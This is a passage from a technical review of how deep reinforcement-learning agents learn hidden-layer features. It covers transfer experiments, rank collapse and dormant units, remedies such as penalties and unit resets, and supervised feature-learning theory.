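For DQV, 62 of the 90 pairs of games had a negative r, meaning the copied layers made learning worse. For DDQN, most values were close to zero, with 7 pairs above 0.1 and 30 below −0.1. r is hard to interpret in games with negative scores, such as Pong and Fishing Derby, because a negative area in the denominator would reverse its sign. Fishing Derby is also the only game in which every transfer appeared to help DQV. Still, transfer worked much worse overall than it does for image classifiers, where fine-tuning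 from another task usually helps.

### An output layer that disrupts the features

To find out why, Sabatelli and Geurts used Catch, a game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball on a 21 × 21 grid. They made four versions, including one with a smaller paddle and one with the picture upside down. Fine-tuning a DQN trained on one version to play another gave a negative r in all 12 cases. They then transferred each agent to the version it had already mastered, again with a new random output layer. The table gives r for these transfers.

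| What learns | Basic game | Smaller paddle | Noisy picture | Upside down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Whole network | 0.02 | −0.22 | 0.39 | −0.24 |

With the hidden layers frozen, the agents became experts again almost at once, so the features were good and a linear output could use them. When the whole network could change, the agents improved quickly at first but ended up worse than agents trained from scratch. With the noisy picture, they caught only about 80% of the balls, while those trained from scratch caught nearly all of them.

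Sabatelli and Geurts suggest that the random output layer and the trained hidden layers fail to adjust to each other. The training equations make this plausible. If the value of action a is w_a · h, where h is the last hidden layer's activations, an error δ in that value sends the correction δw_a back to the hidden layers. While w_a is random, this correction pushes the features in an arbitrary direction. The errors are also large at this stage. Because the agent bootstraps, its targets also come from these untrained outputs.

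Supervised networks also have the first of these problems. As a simple precaution against it, Fayek and colleagues briefly trained the new output layer alone before letting corrections reach the copied layers. The same precaution might prevent some of the failed transfers in Catch. But this problem can't fully explain those failures, since Shelhamer's agent relearned its game quickly after its output layers were removed, even with all its weights free to change.

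In the last version of Catch, the agent got a reward only after catching five balls in a row. An agent starting from random weights learned nothing, but one starting from the basic game's network learned to play. Sabatelli and Geurts attribute the difference to the new game's rewards, not to the representation. That seems too strong, because although the sparse reward explains why the first agent failed, something in the copied layers must have helped the second succeed.

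### Telling the explanations apart

Transfer can fail because the network never learned useful features. An agent that never earned a reward in Venture, for example, may have had no training signal to make it encode anything about the screen. Transfer can also fail because the features are too narrow for the new task, or because they are sufficient but training did not find the right output weights.

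Transferring an agent to its own task helps to distinguish these cases. If a good agent's frozen layers fail on that task, as in River Raid, the problem is in retraining the output, because a working set of output weights must exist. If the layers succeed on their own task but fail on a new one, narrow features become a more likely explanation. Copying fewer layers then shows whether earlier layers still hold information that the later ones discarded. Most failures in the Atari studies can't be classified this way, because Sabatelli and Geurts always fine-tuned the whole network in those studies.

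Features learned for one task can be too narrow for another. Suppose an agent learns to reach a fixed goal in a maze. If two squares are equally far from the goal and have the same best move, their activations in the last hidden layer can be identical without hurting the agent's performance. If the goal then moves next to one of those squares, the two need different values, but no output layer can give different values to identical activations.

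### 25,950 transfers in a maze

*Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miahi and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a maze of 15 × 15 squares. A DQN received an image showing its own position but not the goal's, and got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The researchers trained 30 kinds of agent five times each. They then froze the resulting 150 representations and trained a new value network on each one for each of 173 goal positions, for a total of 25,950 combinations.

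Agents that used ordinary units (ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs) and were trained only on the reward did worse on average after transfer than agents trained from scratch. Many ReLU representations worked very well when the new goal was close to the old one but were nearly as bad as the raw picture when the new goal was far away, as expected from the argument about narrow features. Transfer improved when the network also learned values for five imaginary goals, in the corners and the centre of the maze.

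Changing the activation function helped more. A "fuzzy tiling" activation splits each number's range into 20 bins and turns on only the bins near its value, so 32 numbers become 640 mostly inactive features. Representations with this activation transferred consistently across the maze, even without any extra training signal. So networks trained on reward alone could learn reusable features, but whether they did depended on the activation function.

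Success also required a nonlinear value network. Many frozen representations beat learning from scratch when the value network had two small hidden layers on top of them, but none did with a linear output. Features can therefore be reusable even if they don't work well with the linear readout that many probing studies require.

Wang and colleagues measured six properties of each representation. Several compare the distance between the activations of two states, d_s = ‖h_i − h_j‖, with the difference between their values, d_v = |V_i − V_j|. Complexity reduction is high if d_v/d_s is small on average, because the value network then has a simple function to learn. Diversity is

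1 − average of min(d_v/d_s, 1),

with both distances first scaled by their maximum. It is low when states with similar values also have similar activations, as in the example of the two squares.

| Property | What it measures | In the representations that transferred best |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity reduction | How gently values change as activations change | High |
| Dynamics awareness | Whether successive states have more similar activations than random pairs | Medium to high |
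| Diversity | Whether states with similar values have different activations | Medium to high |
| Orthogonality | How little the activation vectors of different states overlap | Medium |
| Sparsity | The share of features at zero | Medium |
| Non-interference | How little training on some states spoils predictions for others | Not singled out |

The clearest pattern was that ReLU representations with low complexity reduction and low diversity tended to transfer poorly. These are correlations, so increasing both properties wouldn't necessarily improve transfer. Fuzzy tiling representations as a group scored high on both, but those that transferred best had some of the lowest scores in the group.

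The researchers then trained Rainbow agents on the standard versions of Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout, froze the representations, and used them to train new agents on other versions of the same games. The frozen features generally beat training from scratch, while random frozen features were almost useless. But dynamics awareness fell during the original training in two of the three games, so it isn't necessary for transfer. This success suggests that the earlier Atari results were bad partly because the games differed so much, as Yosinski's man-made and natural classes did.

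### Finding the fridge, then the sofa

Some of the best transfer results come from navigation agents. In *Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks*, Wijmans, Straub and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train agents to find named objects, such as a fridge, in realistic scans of apartments and offices. They split the objects in each place into two sets, trained separate agents on each, and tested whether the agents' visual layers differed.

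Comparing activations unit by unit would be misleading, because two networks can encode the same information along different directions, as with Braun and colleagues' matrix Q. The researchers therefore searched for matching directions. Their method finds pairs of directions, one in each network, whose activations correlate most strongly over the same images. The distance between the networks is

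D = 1 − Σ_k α_k ρ_k / Σ_k α_k,

where ρ_k is the correlation for pair k and α_k measures how much of the layer's activity that direction accounts for.

The representations of agents trained on different objects differed no more than those of agents trained on the same objects from different random weights. With the visual layers frozen, a new policy learned to find the other set of objects in fewer attempts than an agent trained from scratch. The same was true for a second architecture. In a similar experiment, rearranging the furniture also had little effect on the visual layers.

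Wijmans and colleagues point out that their two tasks are very similar. Both sets of objects are in the same rooms, so an agent looking for the fridge sees the sofa many times and may use it as a landmark. Learning may also have been faster simply because the frozen visual layers held about 80% of the network's weights, which left much less to learn. The researchers put most of the weights there because an agent with a larger policy can manage the task with frozen random visual layers. Comparing the trained layers with random ones in the transfer experiments would have shown how much the training contributed.

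### Visual features learned without reward

If reward teaches an agent poor visual features, supplying better ones should help. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) compared two kinds of PPO agent in simulated houses. Some learned all their layers from reward. Others learned only a small policy and value network on top of a frozen vision network (DINOv2, I-JEPA or MAE) that had been trained without reward. Each agent learned to reach one object in one house. The researchers then changed the appearance of the house without moving anything. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

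| Visual layers | Training house | New surfaces, lighting and sky | New objects and clutter as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward | 93 | 52 | 29 |
| Frozen DINOv2 | 92 | 72 | 66 |
| Frozen I-JEPA | 90 | 47 | 39 |
| Frozen MAE | 92 | 35 | 26 |

In the training house, features learned from reward worked as well as any others. But replacing just the goal object with another of the same type, such as a different bed, cut the reward-trained agent's success rate from 94% to 58%, while agents with frozen features stayed at 82% or more. The reward-trained agent had learned to recognise one particular bed. This is a fairly harsh test, since the agent had never seen another bed. The CoinRun results would lead us to expect a similar drop.

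Reward alone doesn't explain such narrow features. TD-MPC2, an agent that also learns to predict how its own representation will change, learned its visual layers in the same single house and still did well with the new goal object. Features trained without reward don't always help either, since MAE did worse than learning from reward after most of the changes. Earlier studies disagreed about how much pre-trained features help. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a benefit under severe visual changes, while an earlier study of the same kind of agent found little benefit.

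When the appearance of the task stays the same, the advantage is smaller and depends on the algorithm. In *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning*, Hung, Dong and colleagues (2026) started robot agents with visual layers that had been trained in different ways. The table gives the agents' average success on three tasks with PPO. The last column gives the share of the variance in an object's angle relative to the gripper that a linear probe could explain before the PPO training began.

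| Starting point of the visual layers | Success with PPO (%) | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 86.4 | 0.45 |
| Matching moments close in time | 89.6 | 0.60 |
| DINOv2 | 90.6 | 0.60 |
| Imitating demonstrations | 94.0 | 0.50 |
| Values learned from demonstrations (VRP) | 96.8 | 0.81 |

Every pretrained network beat random weights, but nearly all of the difference came from one task, on which the three runs from random weights varied widely. With EXPO, an algorithm that reuses old experience and also imitates demonstrations, only the last method clearly helped, and the others did about as well as random weights or worse. The probe also predicts performance imperfectly, since the imitation network scored lower on it than DINOv2 but did better with PPO.

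VRP, the researchers' own method, learns values from rewarded demonstrations and also trains the network to rate good actions above others. They added this second part because a network trained on values alone learned few visual features. In a successful demonstration, the position of the robot's arm already shows how far the task has progressed, so the network can predict the reward without those features. To measure how much the predicted value depended on each input, the researchers replaced either the image or the arm's position with one from another moment and checked how closely the prediction followed the change. On a scale where 1 means that it follows completely, one standard method scored 0.90 for the arm and 0.09 for the image, while VRP scored 0.35 and 0.53.

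## How the training signal shapes the hidden layers

Transfer studies usually compare networks that differ in several ways, such as their architecture, training images and training signal. In *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs*, Lindsay, Merel and colleagues (2021) kept the architecture and images nearly constant. Their networks all used the same ResNet architecture and learned from the same kind of images, the view of a simulated rodent whose four tasks were climbing out of a valley, jumping over gaps, tapping an orb twice with the right pause between taps, and searching a maze.

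The reward-trained network was the visual part of the agent that controlled the rodent's body. Four supervised networks learned to predict, from each image, the coming reward, the rodent's task, its orientation, or all three. Two more networks learned to reconstruct the images, and another learned to judge whether two images were consecutive. Untrained networks served as a baseline.

### Comparing layers by which images they treat as similar

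Representational similarity analysis compares networks by which images each one treats as alike, so their units don't need to match. If r_i is a layer's activation vector for image i, the dissimilarity of images i and j is

d_ij = 1 − corr(r_i, r_j).

Each network gets a table of these numbers for all pairs of images, and the analysis then correlates the tables.

Suppose there are three images, and network A's dissimilarities for the pairs (1,2), (1,3) and (2,3) are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. Network B's are 0.3, 1.2 and 1.0. The pairs are in the same order in both networks, so the rank correlation is 1, even if the layers have different numbers of units. Network C's dissimilarities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. Images 1 and 3 are the least alike in A but the most alike in C, and C's rank correlation with A is −1 because the whole order is reversed.

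Lindsay and colleagues applied this to four layers and 2,048 images. Networks with different training signals were fairly similar in the first of these layers, but in the last, many of the correlations between them were close to zero. The reward-trained network differed most from the others on average. In most layers, its closest match was the network trained to recognise the task, which makes sense because the agent had to work out from the images which task it was in. The untrained networks were fairly similar to the trained ones, especially in early layers, so the architecture and the images account for much of the agreement.

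The reward-trained network was also unusually sparse, meaning that each unit responded to few images. For a unit with responses r_i to n images, the measure was

s = [1 − (Σr_i)² / (n Σr_i²)] / (1 − 1/n).

A unit that responds to only one image scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all of them scores 0.

Finally, the researchers counted how many directions they needed to explain 85% of the variance in the last layer, which has 128 units. The table gives averages over three networks of each kind, except for the reward-trained kind, which had only one network.

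| Training signal | Number of outputs | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the reward | 1 | 1.33 |
| Predict the orientation | 3 | 3.67 |
| Recognise the task | 4 | 4.33 |
| All three | 8 | 7 |
| Recognise consecutive images | 1 | 5.33 |
| Reconstruct the image (two methods) | 12,288 | 8 and 10.67 |
| Control the rodent by reward | 38 | 22 |

In the supervised networks, the number of directions was close to the number of outputs, so the reward-trained network might have needed 22 directions only because the agent has 38 outputs. To test this, the researchers trained networks to copy the agent's actions. A network that received only the image did very badly. One that also received the body's position did better, but it learned to ignore the image completely. So the agent's visual layers probably don't serve its immediate movements. They feed a recurrent network, which may use their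 output to choose goals and plan further ahead.

The untrained networks also had high-dimensional last layers, so training by reward may have preserved variety that the other training signals removed. The sparsity is better evidence that training changed the layer, since the untrained networks were less sparse.

A linear readout recovered the task well from the reward-trained network, and the orientation and reward fairly well. The task result means little, because a readout also recovered the task from the untrained networks. Still, these results are much better than those for the Atari agents whose layers did worse than random ones.

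All of these findings depend on one reward-trained network, which Lindsay's team reused from earlier work. The images it learned from changed with its own behaviour, while the other networks learned from recordings. We can't tell from this comparison whether the reward, the changing images or the recurrent network made its layers so different.

Other properties of a network seem to depend little on the training signal. A network of ReLUs divides its inputs into regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the input. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether PPO agents learning to move simulated bodies develop smaller regions around the states they visit most, which could allow finer control. On the task they report in most detail, the number of boundaries along the final agent's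 path grew by only about 50% during training, so the network had roughly two thirds of the final number when its weights were still random. The density of regions depended mainly on the number of units, as in supervised networks.

### Separate layers for policy and value

Training by reward can involve more than one signal. PPO trains a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic), which may share hidden layers or have their own. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of giving each its own hidden layers on the 16 Procgen games, which include CoinRun. It estimated the mutual information between the last layer's activations and four quantities. The table gives the change in each estimate compared with shared layers.

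| What the activations reveal | Policy layers | Value layers |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues explain this specialisation with an imaginary agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To act well, it needs only two internal states, one for a good part and one for a defective part. If it always chooses correctly, its future reward depends on how many parts are left, not on whether the current part is defective, so it needs to encode only that number to predict the reward. The smallest representation for predicting reward is therefore useless for choosing actions, and vice versa.

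Values also depend on what lies ahead in a particular level, so predicting them encourages a network to recognise levels. Garcin and colleagues proved that the gap between average rewards on training levels and on all levels is at most

√(2D² I(Z;L) / |L|),

where I(Z;L) is the information that the policy's layer carries about the level, |L| is the number of training levels and D depends on the range of possible values. If the information stays the same, four times as many levels halve this bound. The CoinRun agent that trained on 100 levels, and seemed to have memorised how many steps remained, fits this account.

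Agents with separate layers also outperformed agents with shared layers and four times as many weights, so the benefit doesn't come from size alone.

The 37% rise in value information in the policy layers is odd, because nothing trained those layers to predict values. The researchers traced it to the data. The value estimate enters the advantage, which determines the actions that training reinforces and therefore the screens the agent sees later. Those screens contained more information about value, and the policy layers extracted about the same share of it as before. (The estimates are rough. The method sometimes gave a layer more information than its input contained, which is impossible.)

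### Layers that deteriorate during training

Hidden layers can also get worse as an agent trains. One way to measure this is to pass many states through the network and put the last hidden layer's activations in a matrix Φ, with one row for each state. The singular values of Φ, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d, measure how much of the activations lies along each of d perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the smallest k for which

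(σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 0.99.

If a layer with four units has four singular values of 25, its effective rank is 4. If the values are instead 95, 4.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the first two make up 99.5% of the total, so the effective rank is 2. The output layer can then set values along only about two independent patterns, however many states there are.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the effective rank of value networks dropped after an initial period of learning. In DQNs trained on recorded Atari games, the rank often ended between 20 and 100 in a layer of 512 units. Scores generally fell as the rank fell. When agents collected their own data, the rank dropped earlier if they made more updates for each new step of experience.

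A second measure counts units that have almost stopped responding. If h_i(x) is the activation of unit i for input x, the unit's score is the average of |h_i(x)| over many inputs, divided by the mean of these averages across the layer. The unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. Suppose four units have average activations of 3, 0.96, 0.04 and 0. The mean is 1, so these are also their scores. One unit is dormant if τ = 0.025, and two are dormant if τ = 0.1.

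*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) found that the share of dormant units in DQNs rose steadily during training. Most units that became dormant stayed that way, and removing them did not affect the agent's score. But a network with many dormant units had trouble learning something new. When it was trained to imitate a better agent, its performance got worse over time, while a network that started from random weights kept improving.

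This reduced ability to learn is called loss of plasticity. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, measured it by saving agents at several stages and training each copy to match the outputs of a randomly initialised network. Later copies did modestly worse in most Atari games. They also measured rank by counting the singular values above a fixed threshold, a count that falls when all of a layer's activations shrink towards zero. Rank collapsed most sharply in games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Anand and colleagues had also found especially little information when they probed agents trained on that game.

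### Moving targets and bootstrapping

Supervised networks can deteriorate in the same way if their targets keep changing. Sokar's team found that the number of dormant units in an image classifier fell during training on fixed labels but jumped each time they reshuffled the labels. Lyle and colleagues got a similar result when they trained networks on digit images with 30 random sets of targets in turn. The networks' error on new targets grew, except in those with about a million weights for only 1,000 images.

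An agent's data also change during training, but this seems to matter less than the changing targets. Dormant units still accumulated in agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded games, but their number fell when Sokar and colleagues replaced the usual moving targets with fixed random ones.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues attribute the loss of rank more specifically to bootstrapping, in which a network's targets include its own earlier estimates. When they trained a network to evaluate a fixed policy, the rank fell with bootstrapped targets but not with actual returns as targets. In a small grid world, it fell even when they restarted the network from random weights for each new set of targets. Since restarting removed the old weights, the loss of rank must be able to pass from one network to the next through the targets.

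But bootstrapping can't be the whole cause. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, studied PPO, whose policy network doesn't learn to match its own earlier estimates. The rank of the policy's last hidden layer still declined in five of six Atari games. It also declined in seven of eight experiments with simulated bodies, which covered four tasks and two activation functions. (Their measure squares the singular values, which gives lower numbers. In the earlier example with an effective rank of 2, it gives 1.)

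In three of the six games and three of the four body-control tasks, the agent's performance eventually collapsed. In the most closely examined example, every unit in the policy network's last hidden layer was dead by then, so only the output layer's constant terms still affected the policy. As a result, the agent chose actions nearly at random, with the same probabilities in every state. The value network still had a high rank, so it had not caused the collapse.

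PPO has a safeguard that should prevent sudden changes like this. Once an action's probability in some state has moved by more than a set proportion in the favoured direction, updates from that state stop pushing it further. But if only one hidden unit is still active, with activation φ(x) in state x, an update for x changes the unit's output weight in proportion to φ(x). This changes the action's score in another state y in proportion to φ(x)φ(y), so the probability in y can keep moving after y's own updates have stopped. The safeguard relies on updates for different states hardly affecting each other, which is no longer true when the states' activations all point the same way.

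### Does low rank cause poor performance?

Networks whose rank collapses often perform badly, but we can't infer from this which causes which. Some researchers have argued that low rank improves performance in image classification. In Lindsay's comparison, the supervised networks did their tasks well despite having far fewer active directions than the reward-trained one.

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, tested the link between rank and score in agents that learn from recorded games. When they varied only the learning rate of a single algorithm, agents with a higher rank scored better. The relationship disappeared, and almost reversed, when they included more algorithms and a wider range of settings. Some changes, such as a different activation function or an additional training task, raised the rank without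 necessarily improving the score. The correlation was strongest in DQNs with ReLUs that trained for a long time on the same data, close to the setting where the problem was first reported.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, distinguished the collapse of the hidden layer from the unlimited growth of value estimates, which is a separate failure. They did 612 training runs on simulated bodies, mostly with SAC, an algorithm that learns both a policy and values. In one task, more than three quarters of the value network's units were dormant, but the agent kept improving and its value estimates stayed moderate.

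In two other tasks, only some of the runs with identical settings diverged. Early growth in the value estimates predicted which ones would, with scores of 0.78 and 0.98 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The share of dormant units scored 0.38 and 0.37, no better than guessing. The drop in rank after learning began predicted divergence about as well as early growth (0.79 and 0.94), but the drop usually started slightly later.

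These networks had 2,048 units in each hidden layer, so even with three quarters of them dormant, about 500 would remain active, compared with 256 in standard networks for these tasks. The number of active units may therefore matter more than the share that are dormant. Dormancy probably still did some harm, because periodically resetting the value network improved the final score in all six pairs of runs.

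Other work from 2026 suggests that dormant units are an incomplete measure of the damage. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) reports that, in teams of agents, methods for repairing units work better when they select the units by a criterion other than dormancy. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes a method that chooses which units to reset by their gradients instead of their activations. A network can also lose plasticity while all its units are active. *SingularClip* (2026) gives the example of layers with normalisation, where doubling the weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient, so learning gets progressively slower if the weights grow during training.

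Changing the rank directly is a better test than correlation. *Relational Spatial Alignment for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) did this for a robot policy. A penalty that prevented the rank from collapsing improved performance, and one that lowered the rank worsened it. Such penalties also change other things about the layer, so this evidence isn't conclusive either.

The results are compatible if only very low ranks are harmful. Lyle and colleagues concluded that an agent needs a high enough rank to make progress, but that a high rank doesn't guarantee it. One of their agents, learning a version of Pong with rarer rewards, made no progress until its rank had recovered. In Moalla's Atari experiments, problems began at ranks below ten, roughly the number of actions the agent could choose from. In a layer of 512 units, a fall from 400 to 100 may not affect the score, while a fall to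 1 leaves the output layer with essentially one feature to use.

### Repairs that leave the reward unchanged

Several changes to the training method prevent the damage without changing the reward, so the reward can't be the only cause.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues added the penalty σ₁² − σ_d², which discourages a few directions from dominating the representation. For DQNs trained on recorded games, it improved scores in all 16 games, with a median gain of 74.5%. When agents collected their own data, the median gain was 20.6% for Rainbow, but DQN's scores fell by 11.5%. The penalty makes the singular values more equal but doesn't ensure that the added directions encode anything useful, which may be why its effects were uneven.

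Sokar's team periodically gave dormant units new random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero, so the units could start again without disturbing the output. With this change, DQNs could make more updates per step of experience without the usual collapse in performance. Recycling random units or the most active ones instead ruined the agents' performance. Widening the network helped much less, since the share of dormant units stayed about the same.

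Moalla and colleagues added a penalty to PPO for changes in the inputs to the hidden units from one version of the policy to the next. With this penalty, they no longer saw a collapse in the two Atari games where they tested it most closely.

Lyle and colleagues tried to preserve what the network could do before training. They added ten extra outputs g_i to the last hidden layer and penalised

Σ_i [g_i(x; θ) − β g_i(x; θ₀)]²,

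where θ₀ are the initial random weights, θ the current ones, and β = 100. This made the agent keep predicting enlarged versions of its own initial random outputs. On Montezuma's Revenge, a relative of DQN that had scored zero throughout training began to score, without any better method of exploring. Attaching a frozen random network's features to the output layer did not help, so the penalty must have worked by changing how the hidden layers learned. It did slow learning in some other games, such as Asteroids, though less so when the layer was twice as wide.

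### Changing what the network predicts

Another approach keeps the reward but changes the form of the prediction. A value network normally outputs one number and learns to reduce its squared error. In 2024, Farebrother and colleagues turned this into classification by dividing the range of possible values into bins and training the network to give each bin a probability. For example, with bins at whole numbers, a target of 3.4 can become a probability of 0.6 for 3 and 0.4 for 4, which gives an average of 3.4. Their preferred version spreads the target over more neighbouring bins.

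With squared error, the correction at the output grows with the size of the error, so a sudden change in the target can cause a very large update. With cross-entropy, the correction for each bin is the difference between two probabilities, so it can never exceed 1. The network also gets a correction for every bin, as a classifier does for every class. Farebrother and colleagues reported better results with cross-entropy in Atari games, robot manipulation and chess without search, and concluded that classification mainly helps networks cope with noisy and moving targets. The rewards were the same, so this is good evidence that squared error was part of the problem.

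Auxiliary tasks train an agent to make predictions beyond the reward-based ones, in the hope that its hidden layers will learn features that help with both. The results are mixed. Lyle and colleagues had an agent predict sums of randomly generated rewards. This raised the rank of its representation and its score on Montezuma's Revenge, but it could slow learning in complex games with frequent rewards.

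Garcin and colleagues tested several additional tasks on the policy's layers. Learning to predict how the game changes helped two algorithms that train these layers on large, varied batches, but it did not help plain PPO. Randomly altering the input images helped all three algorithms. A task that arranged states by their values generally made the agents worse and increased the amount of information the layers contained about the level. Garcin and colleagues suggest that what the task predicts matters less than whether the resulting features apply to all levels.

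*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) goes further and trains agents without a reward function, using contrastive learning to teach them to reach a given goal. The agent explores, and its network learns to distinguish states that followed a given state and action from states in other episodes. Identifying the right state among 512 candidates can provide up to 9 bits of information. Every episode provides such examples, even if the agent never reaches its goal, in which case a sparse reward would provide no information.

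Earlier attempts to enlarge reinforcement-learning networks had often brought little benefit or made them worse. With the contrastive objective, networks up to 100 times deeper than usual worked, and the added depth let agents reach goals in new ways. This shows that very deep networks can learn from an agent's own experience. But these networks also used normalisation, a different activation function and connections that bypass layers, so the result does not show how much of the improvement is due to the objective.

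Together, these experiments suggest that the learning method causes much of the damage often attributed to reward. The clearest evidence is that changing labels harms supervised networks in a similar way, and that several repairs work without changing the reward. Wang and colleagues' results with maze agents also support this, since the activation function largely determined whether features learned from the same reward were reusable.

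Rare rewards still cause harm by themselves. In the Atari game Phoenix, Moalla and colleagues found that sharing hidden layers between the policy and the value estimate helped. When they hid each reward from the agent with 90% probability, sharing became harmful. The game and the learning method stayed the same, so the difference must come from how often the agent received a reward.

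## What theory predicts

Experiments show that some training methods produce better features than others, but they rarely explain why training produces useful features at all. Theorists have proved some answers for much simpler networks, mostly those with one hidden layer trained on supervised targets.

### Two regimes of supervised training

Let f(x; θ) be a network's output for input x, with weights θ that start at random values θ₀. If training moves the weights only slightly, then

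f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇_θ f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The gradient on the right depends on the input and the initial weights, but not on anything the network has learned. Training therefore amounts to fitting a linear model to a fixed set of random features. What it learns depends on the inputs only through

K(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x; θ₀) · ∇_θ f(x′; θ₀),

which measures how similar two inputs are to the untrained network. Researchers call K the neural tangent kernel. Very wide networks with large initial weights behave this way, and they can fit their training data perfectly while their hidden layers stay essentially random.

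In the other regime, the weights move far enough for the approximation to fail, and the hidden layers can adapt to the task. Practical networks seem closer to this regime. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) cites a comparison on small photographs in which the kernel's accuracy was more than 20% lower than that of a normally trained deep network.

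### Finding a few directions among many

Damian and colleagues proved how much data an adapting hidden layer can save. Their target is a polynomial of degree p in d inputs, but it depends on only r directions, with r much smaller than d:

f*(x) = g(u₁·x, …, u_r·x).

The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers. The proof also needs every relevant direction to show up in H, the matrix of the target's second derivatives averaged over all inputs. (Formally, H must have rank r.)

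Under these assumptions, a network with one hidden layer learns the target from about d²r + dr^p examples, while a fixed kernel needs about d^p. For d = 1,000, r = 2 and p = 4, that is roughly two million examples compared with a trillion, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The saving comes from the first training step. Hidden unit j has incoming weights w_j and output weight a_j. The network starts with an output of zero, and the gradient of the loss with respect to w_j is then approximately

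−2a_j H w_j / √(2π).

Multiplying any vector by H gives a combination of the relevant directions, so this step points every unit towards them. The weight decay is chosen so that the same step also erases the initial random weights. The layer then computes random features of r numbers instead of d, and training the output weights is enough to fit the polynomial. The sample count includes d² because this gradient has to be distinguishable from sampling noise.

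They tested the prediction in d = 10 dimensions, with a degree-4 polynomial target that depended on only one direction of the input. Two kernel methods learned only the quadratic part, which left half of the target's variance unexplained. The trained network's excess error fell almost to zero.

The network can also learn any other polynomial of degree p in the same directions by retraining only the output weights, using about r^p examples however large d is. The hidden layer would not help with a target that depends on other directions, because the first step removed them. We should therefore expect even successful supervised training to produce features that help on one new task and fail on another.

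The training procedure is artificial, since it updates the hidden weights once and then keeps them fixed. The assumption about H also matters. Without it, according to a partly heuristic argument, gradient descent needs at least about d^(p/2) examples to learn some polynomials that depend on a single direction.

### Two relevant bits

A smaller case shows the mechanism more directly. Take d input bits, each −1 or 1, and the target y = −x₁x₂, which is 1 if the first two bits differ and −1 if they match. No single bit is correlated with y, but four hidden units like those in the earlier probing example can compute it exactly:

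y = ½[max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) − max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂)].

Suppose a unit has small random weights w and a positive output weight. While the network's output is close to zero, the average update changes w₁ by about −cw₂ and w₂ by about −cw₁, for some small c, and hardly changes the other weights. Each update therefore multiplies w₁ − w₂ by about 1 + c and w₁ + w₂ by about 1 − c. If w₁ starts at 0.03, w₂ starts at 0.01 and c stays at 0.1, then after 30 updates w₁ is about 0.175 and w₂ about −0.174. The unit now responds to x₁ − x₂, although both weights started positive. Units with negative output weights move towards x₁ + x₂ in the same way.

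Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that ordinary training of both layers together learns this target from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. The neural tangent kernel needs about d². Only a small share of the units has to find the two bits, because a unit's output weight grows along with its hidden weights, and these units soon dominate. (Damian's bound shows no saving here, since with p = 2 both of its counts are about d².)

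With more relevant bits, the problem gets hard for both methods. To learn the product of k bits, kernels need about d^k examples. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) cites a proof that a form of gradient descent can learn it with about d^(k−1), a factor of d fewer. The count still rises steeply with k because no smaller group of bits gives any clue to the answer.

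### The average-gradient account

These proofs cover particular targets. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) proposes a rule for trained networks in general. Let W be a layer's weight matrix and h its input. The proposal is that training makes WᵀW proportional to

G = (1/n) Σ_i ∇_h f(h_i) ∇_h f(h_i)ᵀ,

the average gradient outer product over n training examples. G is large in the directions where a small change in h affects the output most, so a layer that follows the rule amplifies whatever matters to the output.

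The rule holds in the two-bit example. The gradient of −x₁x₂ is (−x₂, −x₁, 0, …, 0), so G has a 1 in each of its first two diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. For the four units above, WᵀW has a 4 in the same two entries and zeros elsewhere.

Some agreement is automatic, however. By the chain rule, G always has the form WᵀBW for some matrix B, so it is zero along any direction that W maps to zero. The match was closer in settings where theory predicts feature learning, such as networks with small initial weights, and this is more informative.

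A harder test is to give G to a method that can't learn features by itself. A Recursive Feature Machine, as *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) writes it, predicts

f(x) = Σ_i α_i φ_M(x_i, x),

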